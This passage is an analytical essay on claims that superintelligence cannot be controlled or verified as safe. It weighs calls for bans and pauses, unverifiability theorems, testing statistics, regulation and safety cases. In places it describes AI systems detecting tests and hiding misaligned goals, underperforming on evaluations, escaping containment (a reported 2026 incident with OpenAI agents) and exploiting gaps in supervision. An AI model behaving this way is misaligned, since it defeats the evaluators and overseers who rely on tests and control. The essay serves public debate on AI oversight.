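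He asked for more in August 2023, in an essay for *Nautilus* magazine with Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), they cite the paper as making the case that the control problem has no solution. They argue that controlling a superintelligence would require tools to explain and predict its choices and to verify those explanations and predictions, and that people cannot have such tools. OpenAI had just announced a four-year programme to solve alignment, and they say it cannot succeed. They would have supported the company if it had stopped developing more powerful language models and put all its resources into aligning AI of limited ability. They end by recommending a pause now, while people collectively consider the consequences.

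Hunt then wrote his own opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He writes that "we now know" the control problem has no solution, again citing the 2022 paper. According to Hunt, Yampolskiy found that people cannot predict the actions even of AI far short of superintelligence. This goes beyond the proof, which is about systems smarter than the people predicting them and leaves room for statistical predictions. Hunt demands a global pause on new frontier models, such as GPT-5, during a public debate on safety. He also argues that all efforts at "safer AI", from executive orders to industry standards, enable reckless development by encouraging the belief that somebody will have a solution in time. This contradicts the 2022 paper, in which Yampolskiy asks for more of this work.

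By 2026 Yampolskiy was asking for a permanent ban. "A pause is not enough," he told Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification (2026), in an interview recorded on 1 September. He compared a controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, saying it would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a serious mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever attacked it. He said he was publishing further proofs to convince people who still doubted that such a machine was impossible. His ban would cover only general superintelligence, so a company could still train a model that only folds proteins.

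In *Roman Yampolskiy*, a 2026 episode of Brian Keating's podcast Into the Impossible, he asked for a more conditional pause in frontier development, one "contingent on someone solving control". If he is right that nobody can solve it, the pause becomes a permanent ban. He said that if he is wrong, he will be very happy to enjoy the resulting utopia.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a notice advertising the episode, describes control as "mathematically impossible". But when Keating asked why the halting problem mattered so much to the argument, Yampolskiy answered, "it's not important". He said developers design a program rather than pick one at random from all possible programs, so they could restrict themselves to programs that halt. CSER raised a similar objection to the containment theorem. Yampolskiy said his real concern is systems that learn, improve themselves and interact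 with other agents, because testers would not know which behaviour to look for.

He also told Keating that he had surveyed more than 50 impossibility results and that refuting one would not change his argument, because none of them is crucial. But as the previous section explained, none of these results proves his conclusion without a further premise, so having many of them does not strengthen his argument the way independent proofs would.

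Stop AI, a civil disobedience group, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the destruction of every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4. Its proposal makes an impossibility claim but cites no theorem. The group argues that no experiment can show that AGI will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". It is true that no experiment can show this, but the same is true of bridges and vaccines.

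The group would also limit the training of any neural network to 10<sup>12</sup> operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. This limit would rule out the protein-folding models that Yampolskiy wants to keep. And the group wants a federal agency whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". Officials chosen for this belief would be poorly suited to judge any later evidence that control had become possible.

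### Campaigns that argue without a proof

The best-known call for a ban is the statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports developing it and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The statement cites no theorem and does not claim that control is impossible.

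In the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry, one of the signatories, says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Superintelligence is usually defined only as AI that is much smarter than people, so the claim that it would be uncontrollable needs its own argument. The institute gives more weight to public opinion. In its US poll, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

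ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers in several countries, also avoids theorems. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, states that "no method exists to contain or control such a system", and it supports its campaign with expert warnings and the names of more than 125 British lawmakers. Unlike an impossibility theorem, this statement is about what people can do now, and it would stop being true if somebody invented a method.

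Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, gave a fuller argument in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants an international ban because there is "no technical solution in sight". He writes that engineers grow AI systems out of data without understanding the result, and that research on controlling these systems is falling far behind their abilities. He mentions their "inherent unpredictability and uncontrollability", which sounds like a claim about all possible methods, but he offers no proof of it. He then argues that even if one brilliant scientist did find a solution, another company or country could still rush ahead and build an unsafe system.

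This argument supports government action even if control is possible, since a safety method protects people only if every developer uses it. It supports a ban less clearly, because once a reliable method existed, a law requiring everyone to use it might be enough. Miotti would need to add that governments could not enforce such a law, or could not enforce it as easily as a ban. He does argue that a ban is enforceable for now, because a handful of firms make the most advanced chips, and satellites can find large data centres.

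In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti argues mostly from events and cites no theorem. He cites the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also cites the OpenAI agents that broke out of containment that summer and hacked another company. He rejects the proposal by several AI companies' chief executives to "pace" development, arguing that slowing down would not reduce the threat. Later that month, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

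Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that the same incident confirmed his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from any confinement. The escape shows that one company's confinement failed, and it is good evidence that companies overestimate their safeguards, but it doesn't show that nobody could build better confinement.

Politicians who support a halt also tend to rely on authority. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt (not the Hunt who wrote with Yampolskiy) repeats warnings from the head of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, US Representative Yassamin Ansari asks how many more engineers at the leading companies need to warn Congress before it acts. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills to ban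 superintelligence were under way in the UK and the US by September 2026.

### The argument, premise by premise

The writers who do cite proofs share an argument, although none of them sets it out in full:

1. Nobody can guarantee that people will keep control of a superintelligence.
2. If people lose control of it, humanity could become extinct.
3. Nobody should take a risk of human extinction without a guarantee against it.
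4. So nobody should build a superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject at least one of them.

The premise that nobody can guarantee control of AI is the easiest to accept, and it doesn't need the theorems of Turing or Rice. To support it, Hunt and Yampolskiy need only the point from the previous section that any proof or program may contain undetected errors, so people can have only limited confidence in it. The same is true of every other program.

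The campaigners often go further and claim that control will almost certainly fail. Hunt and Yampolskiy start from limited confidence and end by calling it "all but certain" that artificial general intelligence will escape human control. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, an essay for Daily Philosophy, Yampolskiy writes of "an almost guaranteed event" that could cause an existential catastrophe. When Hagens asked about his estimate of a 99% chance of extinction, he replied that the number "just represents the impossibility" of building a controlled superintelligence. But the lack of a guarantee is compatible with either a 99% or a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, so the claim that control will almost certainly fail also requires an account of how it would fail.

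Hunt argues in Scientific American that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however small. If so, a slight imperfection could be as bad as a large one. But this assumes that the machine would try to get past the safeguards. A system whose aims roughly matched those of its makers might have no reason to look for holes. Whether developers can build such a system is the point in dispute, so Hunt can't assume the answer.

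Yampolskiy tells Keating that if a system makes billions of decisions every minute and an error happens once in a billion decisions, the error will come very soon. Suppose the system makes one billion decisions a minute, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Humanity would then have about a 37% chance of surviving the first minute and about a 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> chance of surviving the first hour.

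The arithmetic is right, but it treats every error as fatal. If people could recover from all but one error in a trillion, the risk would be about one in two million per year. Nobody knows what fraction of errors would be fatal. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because copies of the same model have the same training and may all behave well or all fail together. In that case the risk depends mostly on whether the developer got the training right, and much less on the number of decisions.

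**Possible extinction.** This premise rests on expert judgement, not on the impossibility theorems. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams. A reply to Miotti, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, dismisses a machine takeover as a science-fiction trope with no realistic basis.

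Readers who side with Hinton still have to decide how much risk "could" covers. A 10% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-trillion chance both satisfy the second premise, and the third premise, as it stands, forbids both.

The argument depends more on a value premise than on any proof. The premise is that nobody should take a risk of extinction without a guarantee of safety. The best reason for it is that nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. Yampolskiy agrees that imperfect software can be good enough for podcasts and the internet, but he asked Keating whether he would trust any large software package if a single mistake would be the last.

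Yampolskiy also answers the objection that people live with unreliable agents all the time. He told The Great Simplification that nobody has ever created a safe human being, since any employee may steal data and any spouse may cheat. Society copes, he argues, because people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain an individual. A group could not restrain something a million times smarter. Hunt and Yampolskiy add that the entire future of humanity, perhaps billions of years, is among the things at stake, so a system that stays safe for only a decade or two is not safe enough.

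These are good reasons for a standard much stricter than the one for aircraft, but they don't establish that the standard must be certainty. Not building superintelligence offers no guarantee against extinction either. The article on "misguided panic" lists asteroids, runaway climate change and engineered viruses among the threats that advanced AI might help people survive. If the third premise forbids every option that leaves some risk of extinction, it forbids both building superintelligence and not building it, so people have to compare the size of the risks.

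The comparison may well favour a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that building a superintelligence today carries a 5% risk of extinction and that ten years of safety research would reduce this to 1%. Suppose also that an early superintelligence would have prevented other threats that carry a 0.1% risk over those ten years. Waiting then removes four percentage points of risk and adds 0.1. Someone could prefer waiting in this case without relying on a theorem or demanding certainty. The article's example of AI-designed vaccines does little to change the result, because Yampolskiy and Miotti would both allow AI tools for such purposes.

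The claim that control is impossible weakens this argument for a *temporary* pause. If research could not reduce the 5% risk at all, a ten-year pause would gain humanity little beyond those ten years, and the choice would be between a permanent ban and accepting the risk.

### Leike's reply: "good enough"

In Scientific American, Hunt reports raising the demand for near-perfect safety with Jan Leike, whom he describes as OpenAI's head of AI safety. Leike replied that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the exact bar depends on how the technology develops. Hunt then asked what would happen if "foom", a sudden runaway growth in intelligence, came before anyone had strong solutions. "You already know the answer to this question," Leike said. Hunt takes this as support for an immediate global pause.

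Leike is right to reject perfection as the standard. But in his reply he doesn't say what standard should replace it or who decides when a system has met it. His employer was building the technology, so outsiders had reason to want someone else to decide.

Hunt's follow-up question also weakens his own position. He asked about foom arriving before any strong *probabilistic* solutions, which implies that such solutions would make a difference, but elsewhere in the article he writes that "we can't accept probabilistic solutions" at all. The exchange does support a rule that AI's abilities must not get ahead of adequate safeguards. That could justify a pause, but only until the safeguards are good enough.

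Hunt refused to accept anything less than airtight solutions partly because he expected general AI to become superintelligent "essentially overnight". He suggested that reports about an OpenAI project called Q* might mean this had already happened, but it had not. In September 2026 Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could start around 2027, and that he did not know how long it would take to "fully blow up". A slower process would give people more chances to notice and correct problems, so Hunt's worry is more justified if the process is fast.

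At the end of the article, Hunt describes a friendly disagreement with Yampolskiy over how much safety research could help. Yampolskiy thought it might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

However, a proof of impossibility would make the chance zero, not 1%. Yampolskiy told Hagens that people should answer "zero" when someone asks about the odds of building a perpetual motion machine. The weaker claim that control is very unlikely is enough for his purpose. Anyone who believes that superintelligence has a 98% chance of escaping human control already has an overwhelming reason not to build it, and raising the figure to 100% adds very little.

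The forum post *designing for perpetual control*, which defends the claim that AI cannot be controlled, calls it a "nitpick" to object that nobody can be 100% certain of this, on the grounds that nobody should stake humanity on the hope that a fundamental physical law turns out to be false. It is reasonable to demand more certainty from people who want to take the risk than from people who want to avoid it. But the comparison with physics assumes that somebody has derived the impossibility of control from a well-tested law, which Landry and Ellen's argument from natural selection, for example, doesn't do.

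### A ban that could later end

*The Control Problem*, an online essay, raises the possibility that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on the separate point that nobody has found one. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that researchers were not on course to solve the problem in time, on the first critical try. He added that he was not making the "much stronger claim" that anything was impossible in principle. His weaker claim is just as alarming for someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence next year.

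The two claims have different implications for ending a halt, and campaigners sometimes call for a halt that does not fit the claim they make.

| Source | Ground | Demand | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2022 paper | Control is unsolvable | Consider limited moratoriums and partial bans | Gives no condition |
| Hunt and Yampolskiy | Control is unsolvable | Pause now | Collective reflection on the consequences |
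| Scientific American | Control is unsolvable | Global pause on frontier models | A debate on safety |
| Into the Impossible | Nobody can control superintelligence, and probably nobody ever will | Pause on frontier models | A solution to the control problem |
| The Great Simplification | Control is unsolvable | Permanent ban on general superintelligence | Nothing |
| Stop AI | No experiment can show lasting safety | Permanent ban on general AI | Nothing |
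| October 2025 statement | No consensus that superintelligence would be safe | Prohibition | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Persuasion (Miotti) | No solution in sight | International ban | Gives no condition |

The mismatch is clearest in the two pieces that Hunt wrote or co-wrote. If no solution exists, a debate will not produce one and could only help people accept a permanent ban. The October 2025 statement, by contrast, sets conditions for lifting its ban. These would be pointless if its signatories regarded control as provably impossible, but they make sense if control is merely unsolved.

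A ban is also easier to defend on the weaker ground. Its supporters don't have to show that every future method will fail, and a critic can't refute them by finding a gap in a proof. Like Hunt and Yampolskiy, they can invoke the precautionary principle that companies should have to show a dangerous product is safe before releasing it.

According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how people could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. He thinks the October 2025 proposal would lead to an official institution under a group of governments developing superintelligence, which he calls "the worst possible way" to build it. If scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe only by testing a finished one, a ban until they agree would either be permanent in practice or need an exception for the project it is meant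 to prevent.

Scientists might instead become confident through theory and through experiments on weaker systems, much as engineers judge a bridge before anyone drives over it. But evidence about weak systems may not apply to much stronger ones. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. He also thinks nobody has compelling evidence that the plans will survive the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, according to Reed's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with him. This is an "unsolved" position, and scientists would need that evidence before they could agree to lift a ban.

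The statement asks for consensus, not proof, so scientists could satisfy it while some uncertainty remained. The conditional pause that Yampolskiy described to Keating would not even require people to agree beforehand on whether control is possible, because it would last until someone solved the problem. Its weakness is that companies eager to resume would have an incentive to announce a solution prematurely, and someone would have to judge whether they had one.

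## Unverifiability and the dispute over mandatory testing before release

People deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release rely mostly on pre-deployment testing, which checks the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Governments have considered making such tests compulsory. But since 2025, several authors have argued that no test or other procedure can establish with certainty that an AI system is safe or aligned.

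Four recent papers make this unverifiability claim formally. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Scientific Reports, a peer-reviewed journal. The other three are preprints, and two contain mistakes that affect what their results imply about testing.

### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint first posted in March, Agarwal (2026) argues that a procedure for certifying alignment can have any two of three desirable properties but never all three. The properties are soundness (never passing a misaligned system), completeness (never rejecting an aligned one), and tractability (having a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size).

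The main support for this is a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns of activity. They proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can be both right about every such network and always fast.

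This is a worst-case result, like Rice's theorem, but it applies more directly to current AI. Agarwal points out that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so they don't meet the conditions of Rice's theorem. Checking these models is decidable but may take too long.

Agarwal also names tools that achieve each pair of properties. Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou are sound and complete but can take exponential time, though engineers can still use them on moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. Bound-propagation tools, which calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce, are sound and fast but certify only limited ranges. Benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, are fast and work on any model, but a misaligned model can pass them. Agarwal puts all current methods of evaluating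 alignment in the last group.

In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both of its inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A bound-propagation tool certified this for boxes covering up to 49% of that region and was inconclusive for larger ones. Agarwal takes this to confirm the trilemma. However, the network was only 95% accurate, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 in part of the region, in which case the tool was right not to certify the whole region.

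### What testers can learn from behaviour alone

Agarwal's second theorem is that any sound and fast procedure must reject some aligned systems, because it can try only finitely many inputs. The example is a model that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries none of those numbers cannot tell the models apart.

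But one query is nearly enough to determine whether the model is aligned. If the model outputs 1 for the number 0.05, its threshold is below 0.05 and it is aligned. If it outputs 0, it is misaligned, unless its threshold is exactly 0.05. In calculating how many aligned models a tester must reject, Agarwal avoids this by choosing the alignment standard after the tester has chosen the queries. An examiner who can read θ can tell whether the model is aligned without any queries.

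Agarwal's experiment also shows that examiners can learn about inputs they haven't tried. The bound-propagation tool certified infinitely many inputs by calculating with the network's weights, the numbers set during training. So the second theorem is about testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It holds for them because two large models can give the same outputs for every prompt in a test and different outputs for the next one. The trilemma still holds because the NP-completeness result is enough to establish it. But a regulator who wants more than behavioural evidence has good reason to ask for access to the weights.

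Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a more sweeping argument in a 2025 opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It summarises his paper in AI & Society, which he describes as peer-reviewed. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules equally well. Infinitely many such alternatives exist, so Arvan concludes that nobody can find out whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves, and that safety testing provides at best "an illusion".

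This is a version of an old puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far is green, but is also "green if examined before some future date, and otherwise blue". Few people conclude that nobody can know what colour emeralds are. Two hypotheses can fit the data equally well without being equally likely. If they couldn't, drug trials and bridge inspections couldn't provide evidence of safety either.

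Arvan therefore needs a reason to think that hidden misalignment is more likely than a sudden change in the colour of emeralds. His reason is that models can tell when they are being tested, and that the best strategy for a model with misaligned goals is to hide those goals. This is the more worrying part of his case, but it is a claim about how models behave, which researchers have to investigate by experiment.

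He extends his conclusion to research on models' inner workings, arguing that users could give a model an "uncountably large" number of prompts. But every prompt is a finite string of characters, and a model with a fixed context window accepts only a finite, though extremely large, number of them. Two models that would act differently on the same input must differ somewhere in their weights or code, so evidence of the difference exists even if nobody can yet interpret it.

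### What 10,000 clean tests show

The first section's calculation for 3,000 prompts without a failure follows a general rule. If a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

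The true number could be much lower, since a model that never fails would pass the same tests. The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

- **The tests are independent.** Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions in 100 wordings each, and the model treats all the wordings of a question alike. The tester then has only 100 independent results, and the bound rises to 3%, or three million failures.
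- **The tests are a random sample of real use.** An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and anyone who finds one prompt that works can send it thousands of times.
- **The tester recognises every failure.** If graders miss half of the failures, the bound doubles.
- **The model behaves alike in tests and in use.** If it can tell the difference, as Arvan fears, even a million clean tests may reveal nothing about how it behaves in use.

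Testers cannot check the last assumption by running more tests of the same kind. They might instead use prompts copied from real conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests, or look for signs in the model's internal activity that it has recognised a test.

How much the bound matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If users can report a failure and the developer can repair it, the first weeks after release provide far more data than any test. But nobody should use a release to collect data on failures that could kill thousands of people. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, derives a maximum error rate of one in a billion for systems capable of such failures. Supporting that rate would take three billion tests without a failure.

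Tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Breaking into a well-defended network once is enough to show that a model can do it, but a failed attempt may mean that the model is incapable, that it is holding back, or that the testers lacked tools a determined attacker would use.

### Systems that change after the test

A test result applies to the system tested, and may no longer hold once that system changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June 2026 preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, is about systems that change themselves. He accepts that an examiner could in principle check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though this might take impossibly long. His main new theorem is about whether a system will still be safe after it next changes itself.

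He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into an updated program. He then proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "updating this program does not change its status".

The theorem has some demanding conditions. The update may depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. This is unrealistic, because an AI that modifies itself edits its code or weights, and two programs that behave identically may change in different ways. A program that never produces any output must count as unsafe, although most people would consider it harmless. The update must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

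Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after the next update. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is "safe" if it produces an output for every input, and after the update, no program produces an output for any input except possibly 0. No updated program is safe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can be certain that the update will make it unsafe. However, no algorithm can determine whether a program is safe before the update.

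His conclusion is true of some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it prints "OK" on input 0, and the updated program does on input 0 whatever the old one did on input 1. Knowing whether the old program is safe then doesn't help predict whether the updated one will be, and predicting that is as hard as the halting problem. So for some update rules, no general checker can work, but developers can choose other rules.

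Gumbau Mezquita himself describes ways around the problem. Developers could restrict a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, in which case the theorem may not apply. They could also make the system stop after every change until somebody has checked the new version. A testing law could similarly require a new evaluation after each major update, though this would be harder to apply to a system that never stops learning.

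He also proves that if a testing scheme examines finitely many inputs and passes every system that handles them all correctly, then some system passes and misbehaves on every other input. His proof builds this system from the list of test inputs, which a developer could do only by knowing them in advance. The proof is therefore a good reason to keep test inputs secret. A tester who drew inputs at random after the developer had submitted the system would almost certainly catch it, because it misbehaves on nearly every input.

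Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI supervisor weaker than the system it supervises will have blind spots, and that an equally capable one needs a supervisor of its own. This argument holds only if the supervisor must certify everything the system might do. A weaker supervisor could instead block any action it doesn't understand, though it would also block many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that none of his results shows that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

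### Designing a system that people can check

Melo and colleagues' undecidability proof covers only arbitrary models, and they want developers to build AI from components already proved to behave as intended. They think this supports Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's argument that people can control artificial general intelligence only by building it from provably safe parts.

A 2024 preprint by Melo and colleagues adds a counter that forces an AI agent running in a loop into a final state after a set number of steps. It suggests a limit of about 2<sup>80</sup> steps and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. A computer performing a billion billion checks a second could complete 2<sup>80</sup> checks in two weeks. But 2<sup>80</sup> is also the number of possible 80-bit inputs, and 80 bits hold only ten characters of ordinary text. The developers of a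 model that reads whole documents would therefore need a proof that covers many inputs at once.

According to the preprint, halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned, and developers could use the same technique to build a provably *misaligned* model.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't help. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a certain logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. He takes these structures to represent possible hardware configurations. But a developer needs a proof of one statement about one design, and the theorem allows many such proofs.

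Yao goes further and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". People use machine learning when they can't write down all the rules for a task. But Yao argues that making it safe requires examples that cover every rule in every context, and only someone who already knew all the rules could provide them.

The same reasoning would imply that machine learning can't recognise speech, because nobody can write down all the rules for that either. But people can identify good examples without stating the rule, and models generalise from those examples, though imperfectly. The argument therefore shows only that perfect safety is impossible. Yao assumes from the start that a system counts as safe only if somebody has proved that no input will make it cause a catastrophe.

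Yao also claims to prove that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible ones, meaning that a system chosen at random would have zero probability of being safe. But fractions also have measure zero on the number line, and anyone can name one. Measure zero is a serious obstacle only to someone choosing at random. The paper is also inconsistent about safety rules, since one passage describes safety as highly compressible and another says the rules can't be compressed enough for any feasible network to store them.

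Some of Yao's concerns don't depend on perfection. Examples of rare disasters are scarce, and training for greater ability may work against safety. Both are reasons to expect safety to be difficult, and experiments can test whether training has this effect. Yao doesn't ask for a ban and leaves readers to choose between limiting AI's abilities, accepting some unverifiable risk and inventing new methods.

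### Prohibit, exempt or test

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, writes in Persuasion that pre-deployment evaluations "fall far short" of addressing the threat. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. He argues, without relying on a theorem, that a test showing a superintelligence is dangerous doesn't make it safe, so a law that only requires tests isn't enough if nobody knows how to make it safe.

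Arvan claims to have a proof, but he doesn't call for a ban. In Scientific American he argues that people can make AI behave acceptably only by the means they use with one another, which are police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. Deterrence can work without anyone knowing the model's hidden goals, but only if people can catch and punish a model that misbehaves. That may be impossible if, as he warns, the model misbehaves only once it has the power to escape human control.

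Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research team Google Brain, opposed imposing the duty at all. In June 2024 he criticised SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, because it could make developers liable if somebody used their models to cause a catastrophe. He said it was "practically impossible" for any developer to prevent such misuse. He argued that safety is a property of applications, not the underlying technology, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

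Ng didn't cite a theorem either. He is right that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. But a general-purpose model may be much more useful for some attacks than other tools. Testers can measure how much help it gives, and developers can reduce that help without guaranteeing that it is zero.

Agarwal, who does prove a theorem, defends tests as partial evidence and writes that the theorem is "not a counsel of despair". On this view, anyone who claims a model is safe should specify which of the three properties they have given up and what their guarantee does and doesn't cover. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure as a result on OpenAI's internal tests but notes that it does not bound the model's behaviour outside them.

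### What the rules require

The argument that nobody can prove a model safe counts against a testing law only if the law requires proof. The main texts in dispute set lower standards.

| Rule | Standard in the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | Developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Exempts the model from most of the bill's duties |
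| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm | Requires testing and safeguards, and forbids release if the risk is "unreasonable" |
| US executive order, June 2026 | "Access to covered frontier models" | Lets developers volunteer models for government review |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Evaluation with "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them |

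Ng's objection is most persuasive against the first version of SB 1047, because it is very hard to exclude, even "reasonably", the possibility that a model has some hidden ability. The final version adopted a standard that courts already use in negligence cases, where they consider what a careful person would have done. That standard doesn't require developers to do the impossible, so the argument that nobody could comply mostly no longer applied to the bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom.

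Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because of its scope, not because he thought safety was unprovable. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

The US order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires even less. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, officials must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers who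 take part then give the government access to such models, as NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) reports.

The government can have this access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some news reports instead describe the period as the 30 days before public release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) points out that the order imposes no licensing or pre-clearance requirement.

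The order therefore does not require anyone to establish that a model is safe. The benchmark measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, which is the kind of thing tests measure best. Unverifiability theorems are hardly relevant to the benchmark, though a model that hid its abilities could still mislead the reviewers.

According to The Next Web, the companies that opposed stricter rules argued that mandatory testing would slow American innovation, give Chinese competitors an advantage and set a precedent for government gatekeeping. They didn't rely on impossibility either. The Next Web also reports that an earlier draft of the executive order contained a mandatory 90-day review. This is doubtful, because *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, and BGR says 90 days was the longest access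 the draft allowed. Some industry officials had wanted to cut this to 14 days.

The EU has stronger powers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface, or request its source code. With enough access, its examiners could study more than the model's behaviour, which is all that the testers in Agarwal's second theorem can observe.

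Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. So the developer has to test its model, but doesn't have to prove that it is safe. If the tests reveal no serious problem, the model stays on the market, even though a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety than a failed one is of danger.

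### Safety cases

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases is one answer to the lack of proof. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

A developer might argue, for instance, that its model will not enable an unskilled user to carry out a major cyberattack. It could support this with tests in which the model fails at the necessary steps, or with evidence that safeguards would block the user. A reviewer can then challenge each premise, including the assumption that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. The safety case can also contain everything Agarwal wants a safety claim to specify.

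The main difference from the EU's approach is that the developer has to persuade the reviewer that the model is safe. A reviewer can reject a safety case because one of its premises is weak, without having to show that the model is dangerous. But the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

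A safety case for a superintelligence would be much harder to write because it would need evidence that the system will remain under control in situations nobody can safely test. Miotti would say nobody has such evidence. If he is right, a law prohibiting release without an accepted safety case would ban the release of superintelligence until somebody could write one. A company could still build a superintelligence and use it internally unless the law also required a safety case before training.

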